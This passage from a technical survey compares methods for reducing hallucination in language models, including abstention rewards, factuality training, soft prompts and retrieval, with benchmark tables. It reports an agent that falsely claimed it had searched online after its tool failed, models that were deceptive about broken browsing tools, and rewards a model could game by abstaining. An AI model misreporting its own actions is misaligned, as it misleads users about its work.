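Training with the correct-or-not reward produced the most correct answers in all four comparisons and nearly eliminated abstention. Switching to the reward that does not penalize abstentions reduced correct answers by 6 to 10 per hundred questions and wrong answers by 29 to 58 per hundred.

Training did more than make the models answer less often. Without retrieval, the trained Llama answered about 52% of the questions, giving 31 correct and 21 wrong answers per hundred questions. If the original Llama had abstained at random to reach the same rate, it would have given about 19 correct and 32 wrong, so the trained version had learned which answers to withhold. With retrieval, the trained Llama also gave about 7 more correct answers per hundred questions than the original. Abstention can't produce correct answers, so training must have improved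 how Llama used the documents or worked out its answers from them.

Even with retrieval, the trained Llama gave 15.0 correct and 15.9 wrong answers per hundred questions on MuSiQue, the hardest set, so slightly fewer than half of the answers it gave were right.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG with retrieval. The thresholds and the shares of correct answers are calculated from the published figures.

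| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

Moon's small models barely reacted when a prompt stated a higher threshold, but in this experiment abstention rose steadily as the threshold in the reward increased. Between the last two rows, the model withheld about 10 more answers per hundred. About 63% of those would have been correct, which is roughly what one would expect if the model's confidence in them was between 50% and 75%.

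Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but the score they use to compare models also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2. A developer should therefore set the reward according to how much an abstention is worth to the product's users.

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach abstention, though more crudely. In R-Tuning, the developer finds the questions a model can't answer and fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues' version sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label if none was right. Without retrieval, this cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% of questions to 11.3%, slightly better than reinforcement learning did, but correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. On GSM8K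 math problems, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time, whereas the model trained with the reward of +1, 0 or −1 answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training. The labels stay fixed while the model changes, and training on them seems to have made the model more likely to decline questions in general.

Trained abstention can also be fragile, as Moon's version of OLMo 3 showed when a request for a short reply undid it.

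### Rewards for long answers

When only a few claims in a long answer are doubtful, a model can't abstain from the whole answer, so training has to make it drop or correct those claims.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) showed how to train a model to be more factual without human labels. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a program estimated how truthful each one was, and the answer rated more truthful in each pair became the preferred one for training. One version of the program checked facts against reference text, and another used the model's own confidence. The training data included medical questions and biographies. The biography data covered 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing, with ten short biographies of each.

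*FLAME* (2024) compared this recipe with one that used biographies written with retrieved documents as the preferred answers. Preference training on biographies that the model had written from its own parametric knowledge made it more factual. Preferring the retrieval-based biographies made it hallucinate more than the version trained by supervised fine-tuning, even though those biographies contained fewer errors. Gekhman and colleagues' result suggests that this happened because the retrieval-based biographies contained facts that the model could state only with the documents, so training it to prefer them taught it to state facts it couldn't recall.

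A second weakness was that the gains didn't carry over to other kinds of question. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested several preference methods on Llama 3 8B. Nearly all made biographies more factual, but nearly all did poorly on other material, including questions with false premises. More recent work has moved to more varied prompts and to reinforcement learning, which scores the model's current answers throughout training.

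The danger with any reward for accuracy is that the model learns to say less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) counters this with a reward in three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that are supported. VeriScore, an automated checker, extracts the claims and compares them with documents to produce both counts. The first part measures precision. The second rewards detail, but each additional claim adds less. The third comes from a language model that compares the answer with one written by a reference model and judges which is better and more relevant. This stops the model from padding an answer with true but useless facts. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

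As the weight on detail (λ) rises, the reward favors adding less certain claims, so too high a weight encourages guessing. For example, if an answer has ten claims, eight of them supported, and λ is 0, adding an eleventh raises the expected reward only if that claim has more than a 73% chance of being supported. The threshold falls to 65% when λ is 0.1 and to 32% when λ is 1. (These figures use natural logarithms and ignore the third part of the reward.)

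*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a score for general quality from a model of human preferences, but it penalizes length, whereas the previous design rewards detail. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user choose the trade-off between accuracy and detail. The researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic answers about 500 subjects, each paired with a target for the share of facts that should be correct. The user can then raise the target by changing a percentage in the prompt, but the resulting biography is less informative.

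### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a much simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if a check finds no factual error anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on requests from real conversations with chatbots. The check works as follows:

1. Before training starts, software searches the web for each prompt, using a known answer as the query, and saves up to ten pages.
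2. When the model writes an answer, the software picks the eight saved passages that best match it.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer beside those passages and looks for contradictions.

Reading the answer once, instead of extracting and checking every claim, made the process two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. But the check misses some hallucinations. In the TechCorp example, it wouldn't penalize the model for inventing a factory if the saved pages had no information about factories.

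The reward has an odd feature. An answer with no factual claims contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, and so does "I don't know". On this reward alone, a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. What holds it back is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training maximises

reward − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the price of moving. A correct answer already earns 1, so the model gains nothing by replacing it with an abstention and pays for the change. Replacing a wrong answer raises the reward enough to be worth the cost. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability, such as maths or coding, fell by more than 10%.

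The safeguards seem to have worked. The share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell by 39%, and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. One set of figures allows a comparison with other methods:

| Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims in long answers | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | none |
| DPO | 66.9% | not stated |
| Reinforcement learning with VeriScore | 51.7% | −22.8% |
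| Reinforcement learning, all or nothing | 45.8% | −1.4% |

AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues give the starting rate for long answers as 61.9%, so the relative reduction is a better guide than the absolute levels.

They argue that partial credit encourages the model to change its style in ways that raise its score without making the answer more accurate. The large AlpacaEval loss supports this argument, but the comparison may not have been fair. They describe the rival reward as VeriScore, and it may have lacked the separate terms for detail and relevance that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* includes to prevent this kind of damage. An all-or-nothing reward also has a drawback. When every answer in a group contains an error, all of them score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, which is probably common with long answers on difficult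 subjects.

After training, Qwen3-8B answered 27.6% of short questions incorrectly, down from 60.6%. The paper's summary reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on the two question sets. These appear to be percentage points, since they average to the same 33-point drop. When prompted to give its best guess, the trained model was about as accurate as it had been before training, so the training had changed when it answered without adding knowledge.

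### Training that weakens abstention

Most reinforcement learning in recent years has aimed to improve reasoning, not factuality. Much of it uses problems that all have an answer and rewards the model only for getting it right. Abstaining is never correct on these problems, so the model learns not to abstain.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on maths problems that can't be solved because information is missing or ambiguous. For example, a problem might give a train's speed and ask how long the journey takes, without giving the distance. The model should point out the gap, but standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce how often models did so by more than 80%, and they confidently produced a solution instead.

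*AbstentionBench* found the same tendency across a wider range of questions. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in maths and science, where developers focus most of their reasoning training. Better reasoning should help models notice when a problem has no solution, and the research on unanswerable problems described earlier suggests that they often do notice. The fault is probably in how they have learned to respond when this happens.

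The lost abstention seems easy to restore. When Shi and colleagues made unanswerable problems 10% of the training mixture, they recovered much of it with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This fits how the model is rewarded, because the training then includes problems for which it is rewarded for declining to answer. It also means that a developer can do harm simply by leaving a category of question out of the training data.

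*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which adds the average factuality score of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer. A model can receive some reward for sound steps that end in a wrong answer, and it receives less for a right answer reached through false steps than through sound ones. Neither term specifically rewards abstention, so the method addresses false statements in the reasoning more directly than it addresses guessing.

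### Soft prompts

Full training takes a lot of computation and can damage a model's other abilities. Training a soft prompt (a set of prompt vectors) leaves the model's weights unchanged. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, trained a soft prompt with 40 vectors for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Training adjusted about 1.2 million parameters, equal to 0.009% of the number in the model. Their soft prompt for Llama 3.1 8B had 128 vectors.

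The training used 8,600 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one. It made the false answer less probable and both the correct answer and "I don't know" more probable. At first the abstention had more weight, and the emphasis then shifted towards the correct answer, so that the model wouldn't settle into declining everything. A further 27,000 trivia questions helped to preserve its recall. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions:

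| Question set | Gemma, before | Gemma, soft prompt | Llama, before | Llama, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 58.0% | 55.0% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 67.7% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| WebQuestions | 40.0% | 37.3% | 52.0% | 41.3% |
| MedHallu | 62.0% | 57.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| SimpleQA | 87.2% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |

On average, wrong answers fell by 2.5 percentage points for Gemma and 3.3 for Llama, while correct answers rose by 0.9 and 2.2 points. The changes on individual datasets are mostly too small to be meaningful. Gemma's improvement on TruthfulQA, for example, was four questions out of 217. The clear exception is Llama on WebQuestions, where wrong answers fell by 10.7 points and correct ones rose by 6.7. On HaluEval and SimpleQA, Llama abstained less than before and gave more wrong answers.

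Siddiqui and colleagues compared the soft prompt only with written prompts, such as "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer". They tested models that had been through pretraining but not post-training, which often follow instructions poorly. A written instruction would probably compare better with the soft prompt on a post-trained chatbot. Even on these models, a written instruction had the largest effect in one case. It cut Llama's wrong answers on medical questions from 67% to 47%, though correct answers also fell, from 22% to 15%. The soft prompt takes little compute to train and is easy to remove, but its measured effect is far smaller than that of reinforcement learning in the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

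### Why a better new model doesn't identify a better method

Companies train the largest models and usually report progress by comparing a new product with an old one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality and coding" in the successor to GPT-5.6 Terra. It also describes better visual reasoning, more precise computer use and clearer writing. When so much changes at once, an improvement in factuality could come from new pretraining data, a different reward, longer reasoning or better use of search.

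The same applies to the fall in wrong claims that OpenAI reported between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Evidence about a model's behaviour can narrow the possibilities a little. GPT-5-mini hallucinated less than o4-mini on SimpleQA mainly because it chose better when to answer, so it is more likely that OpenAI changed how it trained abstention than that the model knew more, but we can't tell from this result what the change was.

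To isolate the effect of a training method, a developer has to train two copies of one model on the same prompts and vary only the method. Wei and colleagues' comparison of rewards comes close to this. Both copies of Llama started from the same weights and learned from the same benchmark, so the reward probably accounts for the difference between 63.3% and 20.5% wrong answers. The comparison provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a frontier model that has already been trained extensively to abstain.

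The choice of test prompts can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a test of performance in cases flagged by users. These cases are useful because they are real failures, but they over-represent the mistakes of whichever model the users were complaining about. If two models each answered 10% of all prompts wrongly, and their errors overlapped only by chance, a test made up only of the old model's errors would show the old model wrong every time and the new one wrong 10% of the time, although neither is better. Real models share many of their errors, so the distortion would be smaller, but it would still favour the new model.

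## What happens when the methods are compared or combined on the same test?

Combining two methods that each reduce hallucination usually removes fewer errors than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes works worse than using one alone. When OpenAI let its o3 model browse the web while writing biographies, the share of wrong claims fell by 18.5 percentage points. For o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, browsing lowered that share by only 2.7 points, because the model made few errors without it.

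A fair test of two methods runs the same model on the same questions four times: with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. The fourth run shows whether the second method still helps when the first is already in use. Few studies do all four runs, and none of the experiments below does them on a single model for every pair of methods among prompting, retrieval and training.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval from the same text

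Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, ran this four-way test on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The 910 multiple-choice questions concerned events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Both methods drew on the same Wikipedia text. Retrieval placed matching passages in the prompt, while fine-tuning continued pretraining on the text and on ten paraphrases of each passage. The models had to choose an option, so every answer that wasn't correct was wrong:

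| Wrong answers | Neither | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.9% | 12.5% | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.7% | 41.5% | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 54.4% | 12.4% | 43.4% | 17.4% |

Retrieval and fine-tuning each reduced errors on their own, retrieval by far more. But adding fine-tuning to retrieval raised the models' error rates by 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points, and by more when the fine-tuning text contained no paraphrases. Llama 2 fine-tuned without paraphrases got 67% of the questions wrong even with retrieval, slightly more than the original model got wrong without retrieval. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the models lose some of their earlier abilities.

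The news test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection, so there was always an ideal passage to find. The same models answered questions on five academic subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Across the 30 resulting comparisons, adding fine-tuning to retrieval raised accuracy in 8, lowered it in 17 and made no difference in 5. Retrieval's lead over fine-tuning in these subjects is somewhat inflated, because the published scores use whichever number of passages, from one to five, did best on each test.

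These models are old, and the test didn't let them abstain. There is still reason to expect the pattern to last, because both methods supplied the same facts. Once the right passage was in the prompt, fine-tuning had little to add, and it could make the model worse at reading the passage.

### Pasted search results and search agents

Software can run a search before the model answers, or the model can decide for itself what to look up. Barkley and van der Merwe (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates*, tried both on 1,000 trivia questions, alongside several ways of checking an answer. The counts are averages over three runs:

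| Model and method | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 604 | 396 |
| Llama 3 8B, search results pasted into the prompt | 675 | 325 |
| Llama 3 8B, short form of Chain-of-Verification | 466 | 212 |
| Llama 3 8B, abstains if five answers disagree | 511 | 139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain question | 674 | 321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, agent with a search tool | 660 | 331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, agent with search, Wikipedia and Python | 599 | 396 |

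Pasting in search results replaced 71 wrong answers with correct ones. The agreement check removed 257 wrong answers but lost 93 correct ones. If a correct answer is worth one point, pasting in search results scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.9 points, and the agreement check scores higher when the penalty is above that. Search supplies missing facts while the check withholds unstable answers, so the two methods address different errors and might work well together. Barkley and van der Merwe propose this combination for future work but didn't test it.

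The agents used the same search engine, DuckDuckGo, and gained nothing from it. One question asked which seaweed grows up to 100 metres long and is farmed for its alginates. The agent tried to reach Wikipedia through its Python tool and received an error message. It then gave the correct answer, kelp, but falsely said it had found it by searching online.

The two kinds of search ran on different models because the study's version of Llama 3 didn't support tools. Llama 3.1 answered as many questions correctly without search as Llama 3 did with it, so it had less to gain from searching. Both are small models from 2024. The chatbots in the February 2026 news test searched far more competently, so the agents' failure is mainly of historical interest, though it does show that "with retrieval" can describe two quite different systems.

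### A cautious prompt combined with retrieval

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Honest AI*, tried all three methods on CRAG, the benchmark that Wei and colleagues later used for training, as entrants in a competition run by Meta. They didn't use the same model throughout, but part of their work is a complete four-way test of a prompt and retrieval. The prompt told Llama 3 8B when to reply "I don't know" or "invalid question". These are the results per 100 finance questions, with abstentions calculated by subtraction:

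| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Cautious prompt | 10 | 41 | 49 |
| Both | 19 | 55 | 26 |

Retrieval reduced Llama's wrong answers by 3 without the cautious prompt but increased them by 14 with it. With the prompt alone, Llama abstained on 49 questions. Adding retrieved text led it to answer 23 more, 9 correctly and 14 incorrectly. A developer who tested each method separately would have expected the combination to do better than either one alone.

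The samples are small, and the questions may have differed between runs. But in the other three question groups that the team tested with the prompt, retrieval also added both correct answers (9 to 12 per hundred) and wrong ones (9 to 14 per hundred). This fits the earlier finding that Google's Gemma stopped abstaining when its documents were relevant but insufficient.

The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to abstain. In the training examples they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know", except for comparisons, questions with a false premise, and questions with yes-or-no or true-or-false answers. The resulting model declined most questions. To recover some of them, the team built a hybrid in which Llama 3 with retrieval answered questions about films where it could, and the fine-tuned model handled the rest. On 300 questions, the best version of the hybrid compared with the fine-tuned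 model as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | CRAG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 11.0% | 3.7% | 85.3% | 0.073 |
| Hybrid | 13.6% | 5.0% | 81.3% | 0.086 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the hybrid performed best. It had the highest score, but it also hallucinated more than the fine-tuned model. It gave about eight more correct answers and about four more wrong ones, and CRAG deducts only one point for a wrong answer. If CRAG deducted more than two points, the fine-tuned model would have scored higher. A difference of about a dozen answers is weak evidence that either model is better.

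Two film questions show both effects. The fine-tuned model declined to name the film Christopher Nolan directed in 2010, but the hybrid correctly answered *Inception*. The fine-tuned model also declined to say which film won the 2004 Oscar for best animated feature. The hybrid found a page that mentioned *The Incredibles*, an Oscar and the year 2004, and gave that title. The correct answer was *Finding Nemo*, because *The Incredibles* came out in 2004 but won in 2005.

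### PRISM and different kinds of error

An overall hallucination rate can hide the fact that a method fixes one kind of error but causes another. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,448 items that separates four kinds of error. Knowledge errors come from wrong or outdated facts in the model's weights. Missing-knowledge errors involve things the model never learned, such as recent news and invented entities. The other two are reasoning errors and failures to follow instructions.

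They tested three changes on Llama 3.1 8B: the number of examples in the prompt, general instruction tuning, and fine-tuning on worked solutions to school maths problems. The table gives PRISM's error rates:

| | One example | No examples | Three examples | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge errors | 43.2% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 13.3% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
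| Instruction errors | 35.3% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Maths reasoning errors | 95.0% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

Adding more examples to the prompt made almost no difference. Instruction tuning reduced knowledge errors by 4.5 points and left other errors nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning on maths reduced maths errors by 5.9 points but increased knowledge errors by 23.9 points and errors from missing knowledge by 17.6 points.

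PRISM calls all of these hallucinations, but its hallucination rate is 100 minus the score, so it also counts failed proofs and replies that break a length limit. Only the first two rows come close to measuring hallucination as defined here, and they may include other failures too. The model fine-tuned on maths became much worse at following instructions, so it may have failed some factual questions by giving unusable answers instead of false ones.

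The experiment used one small model and one narrow training set, so it doesn't show that training for reasoning always damages knowledge. It also had no retrieval condition. But it does give developers a reason to retest a model on factual questions after fine-tuning it for one task.

### Step-by-step reasoning with retrieval

Retrieval supplies facts and step-by-step reasoning connects them, so the two seem well matched. Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (*Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, 2025) tested the combination on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1, with 500 items from each of three datasets. They report that it did better than either method alone. With both methods, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a hallucination rate of 11% on HaluEval, a set of general questions.

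That figure measures how a model performs when given a document already known to be right. HaluEval includes a passage supporting each correct answer, and the researchers put that passage in the prompt. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they used the Wikipedia articles that the dataset lists as evidence. Neither test could detect the search and selection failures that caused most of the errors in the news test.

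Self-verification was the study's most successful method, with about 90% accuracy on FEVER and 80% on TruthfulQA. But the prompt used to have the model check its answer also contained the correct answer. A chatbot wouldn't have that information when answering a user's question, so these results don't show how well self-verification would work in practice.

The self-consistency test had a similar problem. The usual method samples several answers and returns the most common one, without knowing which is right. Kumar and colleagues instead compared each of nine samples with the correct answer and recorded a success if most of them were similar enough. The threshold was low, at 0.5 on a scale where identical answers score 1, so "She was born in Boston" could easily pass as a match for "She was born in Chicago". The study supports combining retrieval with reasoning, but it doesn't show how large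 the benefit is.

### When two methods supply the same information

More recent models offer a clear case of overlap. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) tested a system that recommends engineering software from a database of 82 products. The researchers counted any recommended product that wasn't in the database as a hallucination. They varied three parts of the prompt:

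- Database records described relevant products and their features, and also listed the names of all 82.
- A name list gave the 82 names with an instruction to recommend nothing else.
- A response format required the model to fill in fields such as the product's name, using JSON, a standard format for structured data.

The table gives the share of recommended products that weren't in the database:

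| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 72.4% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Records | 13.7% | 26.2% | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Name list | 2.9% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Records and name list | 3.6% | 16.3% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Format | 85.4% | 82.6% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 3.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% | 7.5% |

If the odds ratios for the records and the name list multiplied, using both would lower the average rate to about 1%. The observed rate was 8.1%, practically the same as for the name list alone. The records added little to the name list because both showed the model which products were in the database.

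The name list worked better than the records, even though the records contained the same names and more detail. The instruction probably explains much of the difference, although the list also appeared several times in the prompt. An explicit rule for using supplied text can therefore matter as much as the text itself.

Without the records or the list, a model couldn't know which products the database contained. If it recommended LTspice, a real and widely used circuit simulator, the study would count that as a hallucination because LTspice wasn't among the 82 products. Most of the unlisted products that the full system still recommended were real too. A large part of the fall from the starting rate of 66.7% therefore comes from telling the models about a restriction, and is little evidence of how often they invent things.

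By itself, the response format raised the average rate by 15 points, but it lowered the rate slightly when the prompt also included the records and the list. The researchers suggest that a compulsory name field pushes the model to supply a name even when it has no suitable one. Some of the rise may come from the counting method, which detected names more reliably in fixed fields than in ordinary text. This difference makes the format look more harmful than it was and understates the full system's improvement.

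### Browsing in o3 and gpt-5-thinking

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card allows a comparison between the effect of browsing and the effect of changing the model. OpenAI asked each model for biographies from FActScore and for detailed answers from LongFact, which has one set of questions about specific objects, such as people and places, and another about broad concepts. The rates with and without browsing come from two separate OpenAI charts. The chart legends list the models down each column, a reading that agrees with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3.

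| Wrong claims | o3 | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| LongFact-Objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| LongFact-Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

On FActScore, browsing lowered the error rate by 18.5 percentage points for o3 and by 2.7 for gpt-5-thinking. The relative reductions were similar, at 76% and 73%, which suggests that browsing removes about the same fraction of errors from either model.

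Adding the two effects in percentage points gives an impossible prediction. Browsing alone saved 18.5 points and the new model alone saved 20.5, so the two together should have brought o3's 24.2% down to −14.8%. Odds ratios avoid this problem:

- odds for o3 without browsing = 0.242 / 0.758 = 0.319
- odds ratio for browsing = (0.057 / 0.943) / 0.319 = 0.19
- odds ratio for the new model = (0.037 / 0.963) / 0.319 = 0.12
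- expected odds with both = 0.319 × 0.19 × 0.12 = 0.0073

Odds of 0.0073 correspond to a rate of about 0.7%. The observed rate was 1.0%, so the two methods together did slightly worse than predicted. The difference is three claims in a thousand, too small to treat as evidence that the methods interfere with each other. Much of the gap also depends on the choice of scale, since multiplying the ratios of the rates instead of the odds gives an expected rate of 0.9%.

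Browsing had a smaller effect on LongFact-Objects, where it lowered o3's rate from 7.9% to 5.1%, a relative reduction of 35%, and gpt-5-thinking's from 1.4% to 0.8%, or 43%. The odds ratios are 0.63 for adding browsing to o3 and 0.17 for switching to gpt-5-thinking without browsing. Multiplying them predicts a rate of 0.9% with both changes, and the observed rate was 0.8%. On LongFact-Concepts, the predicted rate is 0.8% and the observed rate 0.7%. The two effects roughly multiply in all three test sets.

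The benefit of browsing varied much more between sets of questions than between these two models. Biographies contain many dates, places and job titles that may appear only once or never in a model's training data, and a web page can supply them. A model is more likely to have learned the main points of a broad concept. Browsing lowered the rate for another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from 37.7% to 5.1% on FActScore but raised it from 2.3% to 3.1% on LongFact-Concepts.

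The odds ratio of 0.12 reflects all the differences between the models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training against hallucination. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models both to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge, so even the row for gpt-5-thinking with browsing combines the effect of retrieval with the effect of training in how to retrieve.

Using o3 as the starting point also makes the change of model look large. GPT-4o is older than o3, but only 5.6% of its claims on FActScore were wrong without browsing. The 3.7% error rate of gpt-5-thinking is 34% lower than GPT-4o's and 85% lower than o3's.

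OpenAI used o3 with browsing to list the claims in each answer and check them. If a model copied a false claim from a web page, o3 might find the same page and mark the claim as true. That would make browsing look more effective than it was, though the published results don't show how often this happened.

### How one part of a system changes another

Changing one part of a system can also change what another part does. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that, for many questions, changing the prompt's format changed which Wikipedia document the system retrieved. This happened significantly more often for questions that the model answered inconsistently.

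In a system with retrieval, changing the prompt may also change which documents are retrieved. To measure the effect of the wording alone, an evaluator can retrieve the documents once and use them with both prompts. Measuring what users will experience requires running a new search for each prompt.

The choice of retriever can also affect answer length. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested two retrievers, BM25 and E5, with several models on two sets of legal questions, one about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and one called CIVIL. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares numerical representations of meaning. Systems with E5 consistently made fewer claims per answer, which by itself tends to lower the share of answers that contain an error.

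The study also shows that the choice of model matters when the retriever stays the same. On CIVIL, with BM25 as the retriever, 8.3% of GPT-5's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 45.8% of Llama 3 8B's. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 was again the best system, with hallucinations in 20.1% of answers (but an average of only 1.5% of claims), and Llama 3 8B with E5 was the worst, at 48.3% of answers. Those two systems differ in both model and retriever, so their results can't show which was responsible for the gap.

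### Training models to handle poor documents

Methods work best together when one addresses a weakness in the other. For example, retrieved pages can lead a model to answer when it should abstain, and training can teach it to recognise these cases.

*RAGognizer* (2026) fine-tunes a model to detect its own hallucinations while it learns to answer from documents. The researchers added a small component that uses the model's internal signals to estimate whether each piece of text is hallucinated. They compared five versions on a balanced set of prompts, where the ideal rejection rate was 50%. One version rejected 23% of the prompts and had a hallucination rate of 57.0%. The version with the lowest hallucination rate, 3.6%, rejected 47%.

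Rejecting more prompts wasn't enough by itself, since another version rejected 67% but still had a hallucination rate of 43.8%. It must have declined many prompts that it could have answered. (The two figures add up to more than 100%, so either some rejections also contained hallucinated text or the rates have different denominators.) Judging a system with retrieval by how often it abstains can therefore be misleading.

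OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking for a more extreme case, in which the search tool doesn't work at all. Earlier models had sometimes invented information when a tool failed, much as Barkley and van der Merwe's agent invented its search for seaweed. During training, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. The training targeted this failure, but other differences between the two models may also have contributed to the drop.

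Combining the same training with a search tool is more promising than fine-tuning on facts that retrieval already supplies, because the training would do little for a model that never searches, and a search tool can't teach a model to admit that a search failed. Wei and colleagues' results with TruthRL also suggest this, since their trained Llama gave far more correct answers and slightly fewer wrong ones with documents than without them.

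Retrieval can also support training without being part of the finished system. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues used saved web pages to decide which answers to reward. A developer could still add search when the model answers, to supply facts that the weights lack.

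## How are methods ranked by effect size?

A method's place in a ranking depends on what it is compared with. In the tool-recommendation experiment, database records cut the share of unlisted products sharply when the prompt contained nothing else, but hardly at all when it already listed the product names. Researchers build rankings in four ways, each with its own assumption:

- An ablation removes one component at a time from a finished system and ranks the components by how much worse the results get. It assumes that the rest of the system will stay as it is.
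- A full factorial test runs every combination of the methods. It assumes nothing about how they interact, but the number of runs doubles with each method added.
- A meta-analysis pools many studies into one average effect. It assumes that the studies are similar enough for their average to be meaningful.
- A network meta-analysis compares methods that nobody has tested side by side, by looking at how far each improved on a shared baseline. It assumes that the baseline and the test conditions were effectively the same in every study.

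### Removing components and testing combinations

An ablation that removes one component at a time takes six runs for five components, while testing every combination takes 32. With ten components, the numbers are 11 and 1,024. However, if two components supply the same information, removing either one changes little, so the ablation ranks both at the bottom, even if removing both would make the system fail.

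Testing every combination allows a fairer division of credit. The evaluator considers every order in which the components could be added, notes what each one contributes at the point where it joins, and takes the average, which economists call the Shapley value. For the records and the name list, the falls in unlisted products are:

| Percentage points | Records | Name list |
|---|---|---|
| Added first | 47.6 | 58.5 |
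| Added second | 0.1 | 11.0 |
| Average | 23.9 | 34.8 |

The two averages add up to the total fall of 58.6 points, apart from rounding. But a developer who already uses the name list would gain 0.1 points from adding the records, not 24, so the average is a poor guide to choosing which method to add next.

The result of an ablation on one model may also not hold for another. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) tests a system that writes artificial cancer records in a fixed format, with and without retrieval. Retrieval improved one model's output, made no measurable difference to a second's and caused a third's to collapse. According to the paper, a model that handles the format poorly may produce fewer usable records with retrieval, even though the ones that pass validation are richer. An evaluator who counted errors only in the valid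 records would rank retrieval too high.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, ran a full factorial test of medical question answering. Five open models answered ten sets of questions without retrieval and with every pairing of four search methods and four document collections, which makes 850 runs. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions and word overlap with a reference answer on open ones, so their results concern performance, not hallucination. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice sets was:

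| Documents supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| PubMed abstracts | 80.9% | 86.9% |
| Medical textbooks | 80.5% | 83.6% |
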